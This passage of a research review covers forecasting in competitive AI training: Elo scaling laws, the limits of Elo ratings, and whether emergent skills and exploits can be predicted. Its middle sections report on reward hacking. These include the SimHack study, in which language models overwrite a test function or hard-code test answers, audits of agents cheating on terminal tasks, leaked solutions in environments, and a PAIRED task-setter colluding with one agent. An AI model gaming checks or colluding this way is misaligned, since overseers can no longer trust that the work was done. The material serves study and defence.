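The straight-line relationship thus seems fairly general, but the slope differs between games. The similar slopes for Craftax and Connect Four are not very meaningful, because Craftax agents never play against each other. A Craftax agent's rating measures how often it does better than a rival on the same level, and no opponent exploits its mistakes.

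### What a forecast in Elo leaves out

A frontier describes the best runs, and an ordinary run can fall well short of it. Straka and colleagues measured how much single design choices matter in Generals.io. After a day of training on the same hardware, agents that trained only on the moments that had gone most unexpectedly well or badly were 150 to 250 Elo stronger than agents that trained on all the data. If Elo rose with compute at the rate seen in Connect Four, the same gain would take roughly 5 to 14 times the compute.

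Small runs can also mislead about which choice is better in the long term. Straka and colleagues gave some agents extra rewards for intermediate progress. Those agents led the others by 150 Elo after 24 hours but by only 90 after 48.

In Connect Four and Pentago, the exponents hardly changed when Neumann and Gros averaged over their six seeds instead of taking the best agents, so luck had little effect there. Training settings are a bigger problem, as the small-batch runs of hide-and-seek showed.

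Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by forecasting the settings too. They tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate on four network sizes at each of seven budgets. The best batch size grew as a power of compute, and their predicted settings came within about 2% of the best score at the largest of these budgets. This works, but it requires testing more than a thousand configurations before the large run starts.

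Another difficulty is that Elo needs an anchor. Jones used a perfect player and Zheng and colleagues used a random one, but Straka and colleagues used a separate scale for each comparison, so ratings from different comparisons cannot be compared. Even in Hex, the slope depends on the method of measurement. Jones worried that rock-paper-scissors cycles might distort the ratings, and rated every agent again by its games against a single top player. The pattern was similar but noisier, and the slope was 600 Elo instead of 510. Anchors are hardest to find in the games where forecasts matter most, such as Go and StarCraft, because nobody has a perfect player for them.

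Elo can also mislead readers about how much a lead matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that Bradley-Terry strength may grow without limit, while a win rate can never exceed 100%. If an agent with the Connect Four exponent starts level with a fixed opponent, three successive tenfold increases in compute would each multiply its strength by about 3.5, raising its win rate from 50% to 78%, then 93%, then 98%. The third increase adds as much Elo as the first but only about 5 percentage points of win rate.

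The right measure depends on the question. Win rate is enough for predicting when a program will beat every human, which Fogelson and colleagues note a cheap phone can now do in chess. When two programs compete with each other, the ratio of their strengths still matters beyond that point. But strength can grow without limit only if the game leaves room for it, and in Hex and Connect Four the agents reached perfect play.

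None of these laws describes how the agents win. Jones looked for sudden jumps in the curves, which might have shown that agents had discovered a key idea, and found none. But a smooth curve can hide large changes in behaviour, as it did in Craftax. Agents there first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting, although it still earned points, as they learned to enter a dungeon that offers more reward. Around this switch, the smaller of two networks briefly did better than the larger one, contrary to the overall trend. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happened because swapping one skill for another requires no extra capacity, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. They could trace the change because Craftax records each achievement separately, whereas the agents' Elo ratings would not have revealed it.

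## Can new skills and exploits be predicted before training?

An Elo curve can forecast how strong an agent will be, but not which skills or exploits it will learn. To forecast those, researchers can solve a simplified version of the game, search the environment for loopholes, extrapolate from small pilot runs or simulate the training process. All four methods have had some success, but the best quantitative results come from training without opponents and concern exploits the researchers already knew about.

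### Solving a simplified version of the game

Game theorists described some strategies long before any machine learned them. Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, is small enough to solve by hand, and its equilibrium includes bluffing, so it is no surprise when a poker program learns to bluff. *AI Finds A Way* describes two cases from repeated games, in which the same players meet many times. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how the opponent will learn, discovered tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating at first and defecting only after the other player did. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered a form of extortion that theorists had identified at most a decade earlier. Both results surprised the researchers, but a forecaster who knew the theory could have listed both strategies in advance.

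However, a solution covers only the actions that the analyst included in the model. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. An analyst who had never heard of the well would predict that good players choose rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Against that mixture, a player who always chooses the well wins two-thirds of rounds on average and loses the rest, for an average score of +1/3 per round. Once the well is in the model, players have no reason to choose rock, because the well gets an equal or better result against every move. The new equilibrium is paper, scissors and well, a third each, so the analyst would have correctly predicted an even mix of three moves but included rock instead of the well.

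Something similar happened to the physicist Mario Krenn in 2014, though with a search program instead of competing agents. *AI Finds A Way* describes how Krenn used the program to design experiments that entangle photons, giving it two crystals that each produce a pair of photons. Each pair could be in three correlated states, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a design with 10. His calculation was correct for the experiment he had in mind, but the program had arranged the equipment so that all the photons came from either the first crystal or the second, with both possibilities in superposition, which added an alternative he had not counted.

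In hide-and-seek, a model in which agents can only push boxes along the floor would predict ramp defence but not box surfing. Another exploit from that experiment would have been even harder to predict. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. To predict this, the analyst would have had to model both the game's rules and the errors the physics engine makes when it approximates contact between solid objects.

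Analysts have to leave out parts of a game to make it solvable, even when they know all the rules. Noam Brown, who led the development of Libratus, recalled that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and occasionally one and a half times the pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Strong players had ignored such large bets because they associated them with bad play. An analysis that allowed only the usual bet sizes could not have discovered that these bets were profitable. Equilibrium analysis can therefore forecast a type of strategy only if its model of the game includes the actions that the simulator allows.

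### Searching the environment for exploits

Researchers can do without a complete model by letting a program explore the real environment before training begins. *AI Finds A Way* describes a group that rewarded a simulated humanoid robot for finding new ways to move, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The group had assumed that the robot could not move forward with almost no foot contact. But they had also removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls, and it immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

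Researchers now run similar searches on environments for language models. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit in which AI agents tried to cheat on 1,968 tasks in a command-line terminal and succeeded on 323, or about 16%. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained a "Hacker" policy to look for weaknesses in a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human judges.

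Such searches can miss exploits that training finds, because training makes far more attempts. If an exploit occurs with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a search of $n$ attempts misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A search of 1,000 attempts would miss an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts about 90% of the time. A small training run of 60,000 attempts would come across it about six times, and each success would make the agent more likely to try it again. The agent also changes during training, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) notes that the changed agent may discover shortcuts that screening missed.

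*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers who checked their environments before training language-model agents on collective rewards still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of the faults were exploitable leaks. For example, one set of programming tasks revealed the correct solution in the project's version history, and another returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Others were broken tasks, such as problems with no text, so the 305 fixes are not a count of missed exploits.

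A search also can't establish which exploits agents will use. For example, box surfing was possible from the start, but it gave no advantage until the hiders locked the ramps.

### Small pilot runs

A pilot run shows which behaviours training rewards, but it can miss some that appear only at larger scale. In hide-and-seek, runs with small batches never reached ramp defence or the later stage of surfing. Pilot runs can also miss a skill by chance. If a skill appears in none of five pilot runs, it could still appear in up to 45% of runs with the same settings, at 95% confidence ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$).

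Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how much chance affects predictions from a pilot run, even when the pilot is as large as the real run. They trained a language model ten times on each of eight training recipes and recorded when it began to cheat on most of its attempts. They then used the median of five runs to predict the median of the other five, and were off by 23.5% on average. Their method, which simulates training instead of running a pilot, was off by 11.3%. This is the strongest quantitative result so far on predicting exploits before training.

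### SimHack: simulating the training process

SimHack addresses the narrow question of when reward hacking will take over under a given training recipe. Reward hacking means gaining high reward without doing the intended task. The recipe consists of the initial model, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. SimHack may use samples from the initial model, but nothing from the training run it must predict.

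Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A model earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check, which served as the loophole. In the "overwrite" environment, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the code, but did not show the function, so the model could write a lenient version of its own. In the "lazy" environment, the prompt included a few example tests, and the model could simply hard-code their answers. The onset of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks:

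$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

where $H_t$ is the share of attempts at step $t$ that are hacks.

Deng and colleagues found that how often a model hacks before training is not enough to predict the onset. A model that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less, and the same initial model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. Repeated runs of one recipe also varied, so SimHack predicts a distribution of onset times.

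Simulating billions of network parameters would cost as much as training, so SimHack tracks only behaviour. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws a batch of simulated attempts $B_t$ from these probabilities and updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the table of probabilities, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\propto$ means the results for each problem are rescaled to add up to one. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens behaviours the model already shows. The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, including ones that spread from other problems.

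Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of attempts at a problem are correct, 1% are hacks and 79% are something else. If $\alpha$ is (1.1, 1.5, 0.9) and $\beta$ is zero, the hacking share rises to about 1.6%. If $\beta$ also adds 0.02 to hacking, it rises to about 3.6%. The added term matters most when the hacking share is close to zero, because multiplying a very small share barely changes it. A hack learned on one problem can therefore start to appear on problems where the model had hardly ever hacked. The actual program applies this kind of update to changes in the log-odds and smooths it over time.

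SimHack fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to a few real "reference" runs. It weights each attempt by how much better or worse the attempt scored than others at the same problem, as the training algorithm does. A hack therefore gains most when it is rewarded and the other attempts fail.

The full data set contains 325 runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million attempts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight recipes, simulating 100 runs of each. The comparison below uses five real runs of each recipe as the alternative predictor.

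| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The rank correlation of 0.85 means that SimHack put the recipes in nearly the right order, from early hacking to late. This may be more useful than the error figure to someone choosing between recipes. Part of SimHack's advantage over the real runs comes from its 100 simulations, because the median of only five real runs is noisy. The 11.3% error includes a recipe with no error for either method, probably because no run reached the onset before training ended. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

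SimHack was barely better than the real runs at predicting the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached the onset of hacking. Anyone who wants to stop training before hacking becomes widespread needs this figure more than the median, so the improvement is smaller than the headline result suggests.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They picked four hand-designed orders that did well in simulation and tested them in real training. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than under four simpler orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before it. Putting easy problems first was one of the worse choices, possibly because it leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct attempts compete with the hacks. More attempts per problem made the onset earlier, since they gave the model more chances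 to find a hack. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

SimHack has been shown to work only in a restricted setting. The experiments included two loopholes, both known in advance and each with its own detector, and the main test used only the overwrite loophole. The reference runs and the predicted runs drew on the same pool of problems. The tasks all involved coding without opponents, and both models came from the same family. SimHack can predict when a known hack will spread, but not the emergence of a behaviour that nobody has created a category for.

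### What an opponent adds

SimHack needs the order of the training problems as an input. In competitive training, nobody knows this order in advance, because the agents create problems for each other as they learn. The value of a behaviour also changes as opponents learn. A hider's fort loses much of its value once the seekers learn to use ramps, whereas a hard-coded answer passes the same weak check throughout training.

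A simulator for two agents, X and Y, would therefore have to track both of them, with an update of at least this form:

$$S^X_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t, S^Y_t) \odot S^X_t + \beta(B_t, S^Y_t),$$

and a matching one for Y. An error in the forecast for X would then cause an error in the forecast for Y, which would feed back into the forecast for X. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make a related point about the agents themselves: each of them also needs to predict how the others will change as they learn.

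Forecasters who know a game's equilibria still need to model learning, because a game can have several equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0. If the game repeats and each round counts at least two thirds as much as the one before, mutual tit-for-tat and permanent defection are both Nash equilibria. Agents that learned independently kept defecting, whereas LOLA agents found tit-for-tat. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a forecaster could not have predicted the outcome from the payoffs alone. In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria give the same average result, which makes strength easier to predict, but they may still involve different skills.

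Adding learners can also lead some of them to collude in ways nobody planned. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment with PAIRED, a training method with three learners. One sets tasks for the other two and is rewarded for the gap between their scores, to encourage tasks that one can solve and the other can't yet. When researchers tried this in robot control, the task-setter appeared to recognise which agent was which. It applied stronger forces to one and made the task easier for the other, an agent that was also rewarded for a larger gap. Because the reward rules gave the task-setter and this agent a common interest, a careful analyst could have predicted some form of collusion. The researchers never fully established how the task-setter told the two agents apart.

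The order of discoveries can also matter, although the evidence is mixed. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026), two identical copies of a language model compete in a programming contest and often behave very differently, largely depending on whether the first problem they try turns out to be solvable. The models were not learning from the contest, so this shows only that early luck can make identical players behave differently. In competitive training, sumo-wrestling agents with different random seeds developed different styles, but hide-and-seek agents went through the same six stages whether or not they shared a network.

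### Are open-ended systems unpredictable by definition?

Some researchers want to build systems that never stop producing new things, and for such systems there is an argument that long-range forecasts must fail. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products might be the successive policies from a training run. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. Novelty means that

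$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

In words, however far ahead the observer looks, there is always a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)],$$

so seeing more of the history always improves the prediction of any given product. A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer eventually learns everything there is to know about the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it is not learnable, because past channels reveal nothing about the next one.

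If a training run is open-ended, forecasts made before training ($t = 0$) must be less accurate for later products, and watching the run must make forecasts more accurate. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

This follows from the definition, but it does not show that any particular training run is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding policies that could beat people who had learned from its earlier ones. Another of their examples, AdA, an agent that learns from a huge range of simulated tasks, stopped producing much novelty after about a month. The definition also sets no minimum for how fast the error grows. An error that rose from 0.10 towards 0.11 without ever reaching it would meet the novelty condition, even though the forecasts would still be quite good.

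The definition also depends on the observer and on how the observer measures error. A forecaster may be able to predict the general type of the next strategy but not the exact strategy. Some evidence for this comes from a six-legged robot, trained with a different kind of algorithm, that flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet. The humanoid later did something similar when it slid on its hips. Someone who knew about the six-legged robot could have predicted that the humanoid would find a way to move without walking, though probably not that it would use its hips.

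*AI Finds A Way* suggests another class. Agents maximise their average reward, so they often take risks that human experts avoid. Diplodocus, Meta's agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, played Germany mainly as a naval power. This left its western border weak, but the strategy worked because most French players did not attack. Libratus's enormous bets fit the same pattern. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists six classes of risk for AI systems that improve themselves, such as a gradual shift away from the intended goals.

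So far, this reply is only promising. The well-known examples are a biased sample, because people remember and publish surprises. Hardly anyone records the exploits they expected that never appeared, so nobody knows how often such predictions are wrong. Predicting a class is also of little use if it is so broad that it is almost certain to occur. Gong and colleagues attach no probabilities or dates to their six classes.

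### Forecasts that someone has scored

To settle this question, researchers would need to write down forecasts with probabilities before a training run and score them afterwards. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for the skills or exploits that emerge in multi-agent training.

The nearest equivalent is Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which studied small language models trained without opponents. Howe predicted when each model would learn to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in its input. This ability depends on an internal component that looks back at the previous word or symbol. In 30 models that differed only in their random seeds, the component formed about 975 training steps before the ability appeared. Howe then fixed a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the component passed a set threshold. The rule was right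 for all ten models of a new design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

Howe also tested the rule where it ought to fail. In an artificial language where the component was useful for another reason, it formed in all ten models that could not learn the ability, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate or the batch size also more than doubled the gap, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion of training time, which then worked for all five models in a further test.

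These forecasts are made during training, and they require first knowing which component precedes the ability. The same is true of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), in which a score measured at successive checkpoints rose about 40 steps before sustained reward hacking. Howe's study also needs independent replication, because he was its only author and registered the predictions in his own public code repository.

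Forecasts made before an experiment can be scored just as strictly. In *rTaste* (2026), language-model agents designed small research experiments and stated the probability of a particular result in advance. Their forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for forecasts that used only the rate of such events in other experiments.

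Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies in hide-and-seek after ramp defence, but they did not publish a probability, so their forecast can't be scored. If they had been 95% sure, the strategies that later emerged would have given them a Brier score of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, whereas a forecaster who had said 50% would have scored 0.25.

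## When does an Elo rating mislead?

Scaling laws forecast playing strength in Elo points, so an accurate forecast can still mislead if the rating misrepresents who beats whom. Elo assumes that one number per player is enough to predict the result of every pairing. This assumption can fail when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when a large lead is not the sum of the smaller leads between the players in between, when the pool of players changes, or when one rating covers several different games.

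The way Elo ratings settle explains most of these failures. After each game, the loser gives points to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, work out where this process ends. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the share of all games that players $i$ and $j$ play against each other, $P_{ij}$ the true chance that $i$ beats $j$, and $\hat P_{ij}$ the chance that their ratings imply. The ratings stop drifting when, for every player $i$,

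$$\sum_j Q_{ij} P_{ij} = \sum_j Q_{ij} \hat P_{ij}.$$

The left side is the player's true average score over its whole schedule, and the right side is the score the ratings predict. Elo therefore predicts each player's total correctly, but it can still be wrong about every individual opponent.

### Cycles

Suppose three agents play each other equally often, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins half its games, so all three receive the same Elo rating. Equal ratings predict a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, but every result is certain. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a basic example of a relationship that Elo cannot represent. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) says that Elo has "no predictive power" in such games. Playing more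 games would not help, because the ratings already match every agent's total score.

Most games are partly cyclic. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, measured how quickly Elo's predictions get worse as a game becomes more cyclic. They simulated games that blended a cycle with a game that fits Elo perfectly, then tested predictions for pairings they had left out of the fit. With no cycle, the error was practically zero. When the cycle made up a quarter of the blend, predicted win rates were typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The error rose to 19 points at one half and 28 points for a pure cycle. These figures depend on how strong the two components were.

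Equal Elo ratings don't show whether three agents are evenly matched or form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table of head-to-head results would show this, but fitting the ratings reduces that table to one number per agent.

### Leads that do not add up

Elo can also fail when there are no cycles at all. It assumes that strength is additive, meaning that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In terms of win rates, the odds must multiply:

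$$\frac{P_{AC}}{1-P_{AC}} = \frac{P_{AB}}{1-P_{AB}} \times \frac{P_{BC}}{1-P_{BC}}.$$

Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time. Multiplying the odds, 0.55/0.45 (about 1.22) and 0.52/0.48 (about 1.08), gives 1.32, which corresponds to a 57% chance that A beats C. In the example, A beats C 90% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 380 points, but the two smaller gaps add up to only 49. Strength is still transitive here, because A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Such win rates could arise if B plays close games against everyone, while A knows a trick that only C falls for.

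The 57% figure applies if A and C never meet. If all three pairs meet equally often, the fitted ratings give A a 78% chance of beating C, which is closer to the truth. But they also give A a 67% chance of beating B, and B a 64% chance of beating C, although both matches are nearly even. No set of three ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

Elo can even put players in the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. If $\gamma = 0.55$, $\delta = 0.9$ and each pair plays equally often, player 1 averages 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 wins over one game against each opponent, while player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35. Elo therefore rates player 2 about 60 points higher and implies that it would beat player 1 59% of the time, but it loses 55%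 of their games. This reversal happens whenever $2\gamma < 1 - \gamma + \delta$.

Elo rewards an agent for crushing weak opponents, even if it loses narrowly to a rival that beats everyone. A developer who keeps only the highest-rated checkpoint could therefore discard one that beats all the others. Maximising total score may still be right if the agent will face opponents like those in the pool, but not if it has to win a match against its strongest rival.

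### Ratings that depend on the pool

When win rates are not additive, ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues replace B in their example with ten copies of it. The copies add no information about A or C, but Elo's predicted win rate for A against C falls from 78% to 63%. A and C now play a larger share of their games against B, so the fit gives more weight to those nearly even matches and less to the one lopsided match, between A and C.

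A population of checkpoints from a single training run contains many near-copies, because the network changes only a little between saves. Saving checkpoints more often during one phase of training adds near-copies from that phase. If strength is not additive, this alone can change the ratings of all the other agents.

Hamilton and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the log-odds are not additive, the same players can get different final ratings depending on how they are paired. They also prove that if the pairings stay fixed and link all the players directly or indirectly, the final ratings are unique. A stable leaderboard is therefore not evidence that strength is additive, since the ratings would settle even if it were not.

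This matters for self-play, where developers may rate each new checkpoint by its games against the previous one. In a chain of matches like this, a checkpoint's rating is the sum of all the leads along the chain. Suppose an agent moves through three styles, each of which beats the one before it 70% of the time, and then returns to the first. A 70% win rate is worth 147 Elo, so the rating rises by 147 points at every step:

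| Checkpoint | Style | Elo from games against the previous checkpoint | True win rate against an outsider with the paper style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | paper | 147 | 50% |
| 3 | scissors | 294 | 70% |
| 4 | rock | 442 | 30% |

Checkpoint 4 plays exactly like checkpoint 1, but the Elo ratings rise steadily from one to the other and imply that checkpoint 4 would beat checkpoint 1 in 93% of games. Games against checkpoint 1 would have given the outsider a rating of 147. A forecaster who relied on these ratings would expect checkpoint 4 to beat the outsider in 84% of games, but it wins 30%.

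The table's numbers are invented, but developers do worry about the problem. Bertrand and colleagues report that AlphaStar's developers found self-play "more forgetful" in StarCraft II. Rating each checkpoint against all earlier ones would expose the cycle in the table, because checkpoint 4 would only break even with checkpoint 1 and would lose to checkpoint 2.

Later checkpoints can consistently beat earlier ones, with no cycles, without making progress against outsiders. If all the checkpoints share a weakness that none of them exploits, an outsider that exploits it can keep beating them all. The sumo wrestlers trained by Bansal and colleagues had a mild form of this problem, but the Connect Four agents that Neumann and Gros rated against a solver showed no sign of it. Self-play ratings can therefore reflect real progress, but confirming that progress requires an outside opponent.

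*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much the choice of opponents can affect a rating. It describes the rating system of Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle on which language models play games against each other. By November 2026, 39 models had played 147,015 episodes across ten different games. An episode is usually one game, but in poker it is 100 hands. The models played only to be rated and did not learn from the results, so the study is evidence about Elo but not about competitive training.

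Game Arena saves money by scheduling fewer episodes between two models once it is clear which is stronger. To test this method, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and simulated its return to the pool. The three top models came back with ratings 61 to 71 points lower, a drop about as large as the 63-point gap between first and second place on the real leaderboard. The drop came from the choice of opponents rather than chance, since replacing the random results with their expected values changed the ratings by at most 2.5 points. When two models were at least 400 points apart in a game, the simulated scheduler nearly always stopped after two episodes, whereas the real one had played 6.9 on average. The top models therefore had fewer easy wins, which pulled their ratings towards the middle.

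The live leaderboard grew from 23 models in its first release to 39 in a later one. Between those releases, GPT-5.5's rating fell by 27 points and GPT-5.4 mini's rose by 19, although neither model had changed. The larger pool may not be the only cause, because the platform had also scheduled more episodes and updated the software that connects eight of the other models to the games.

### One rating for ten games

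An overall rating can also hide what a system is good at. Game Arena computes its overall rating by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all ten games at once and giving each game the same total weight. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3. The gap implies that Opus would win 50.5% of the time, so the two models look interchangeable. The results of their direct matches are very different:

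| Game | Opus wins | Draws | Sol wins | Opus's Elo lead in this game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 | +284 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 | +333 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 | +143 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 | +299 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 | −442 |
| Dark Hex (Hex with hidden moves) | 25 | 0 | 15 | −2 |
| Coin Game (teams collect coins) | 7 | 26 | 7 | −10 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 | −42 |
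| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 | −65 |

Opus won most of the board-game matchups, while Sol won at chess, poker and bargaining. Some of the match counts are small, with only ten bargaining episodes producing a winner. Sol's 59% win rate at poker has a 95% interval of about 52% to 66%. The Elo leads in the last column come from the larger release and are based on games against the whole pool. When one model was clearly ahead in a matchup, it also had the higher Elo rating, except in Dark Hex, where Opus won 25 of the 40 games though the two models' ratings are almost equal.

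Sol won all eight chess games, so these differences do not fit a simple division between planning and social skill. Some of the differences may reflect effort as much as ability. In the four board games that Opus won outright, it used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol. Sol used about twice as many as Opus in poker and bargaining. But in the Coin Game, Opus used three times as many tokens as Sol and won no more often.

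The near-tie also depends on which games the platform includes. Half of the ten are two-player board games with no hidden information. If more of the games involved bargaining or poker, Sol would probably have rated higher than Opus. Opus led by 26 points in a later release, although neither model had changed. By then the pool had grown to 39 models, and Opus was no longer active in the word-association game, where Sol had won three of their four earlier matches.

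Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their leaderboard assumes "one transitive latent strength can summarize performance across games". They add that the ratings depend on the models, games and episodes included, and that every game counts equally, even if it overlaps with another or does little to separate the models.

A model's overall Elo rating can be a poor guide to how well it plays a particular game. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall rating on the leaderboard, 424, and had played nine of the games. It came first in six and second in two, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where it was 579 points behind Opus.

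The paper also gives each model a profile of six skills, such as planning and social reasoning. To build these profiles, 15 researchers rated how much each game demands each skill. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top in all six, so its profile doesn't show its failure in Dots and Boxes, which appears only in the models' ratings for that game.

### What Elo is still good for

Elo works well for ranking models in a fairly stable pool. Fifteen models stayed unchanged between the two Game Arena releases, and only two of their 105 pairs swapped order, even though 16 new models had joined. Plomecka and colleagues also compared seven ways of combining the ten games. Six put the same four models at the top, and the seventh swapped the fourth and fifth models.

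Elo also makes good use of limited data, because it can compare two agents through shared opponents even if they haven't played each other. Plomecka and colleagues tested this on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models played a full schedule of 6,120 games. Their scheduler used Bradley-Terry ratings to decide which games were still worth playing, and needed only 1,462 games. It put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament and found the same top five every time.

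The exact ratings were less reliable than the order, with a typical error of 36 points. The full tournament put the top two models only 7 points apart, and the scheduler reversed their order in most of its runs. A lead of a few dozen points may therefore be weak evidence of which agent is stronger, particularly if the two have played different opponents.

For forecasting, a trend in Elo is most trustworthy when the anchors and the pattern of pairings stay the same throughout and the rating covers only one game. Developers can also compare the actual win rate for each pair of agents with the rate their ratings predict. Large differences reveal cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) and advantages that do not add across pairs as Elo assumes. This check takes almost no extra work, since developers already need the match results to fit the ratings, but it cannot detect a weakness that no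 agent in the pool exploits.

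## How common are cycles of strength, and which ratings allow for them?

Elo cannot represent a cycle, so its reliability depends partly on how common cycles are among agents of a given strength. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a structure shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of similar strength beat one another. It narrows again towards the highest levels because results depend more on skill than on style. If this is right, Elo should be least reliable for middling agents and most reliable for the best ones.

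Czarnecki and colleagues prove that most such games contain extremely long cycles. Two players can use their early moves to identify themselves to each other, as long as both can still win. Each then looks up in a table whether it should win or lose against that opponent, and plays accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through every identity. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 identities, and Go for at least $2^{1000}$. But nobody plays like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues needed data to find out how strong the strategies in more natural cycles are, because the proof does not show this.

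### Sorting agents into Nash clusters

They measured cycling with a method called Nash clustering. Suppose four agents have the following invented win rates, with each row showing one agent's results against the others:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 30% | – | 60% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 40% | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to all three. The margin of a pairing is the win rate minus the loss rate, so A's margin over B is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

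Now imagine two people who each pick an agent to play for them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of this choice. Here, each person picks A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, and never picks D. Against this mixture, A's average margin is 0.2 × 1/2 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0. B and C also average 0, and D averages −0.4.
2. Put the agents that the equilibrium uses (A, B and C) in the first cluster and remove them.
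3. Repeat with the remaining agents until none are left. Here, only D remains, so it forms the second cluster.

The order of the clusters reflects skill, and the size of each cluster reflects how much cycling there is at that skill level. In a game with no cycles or draws, every cluster would contain one agent.

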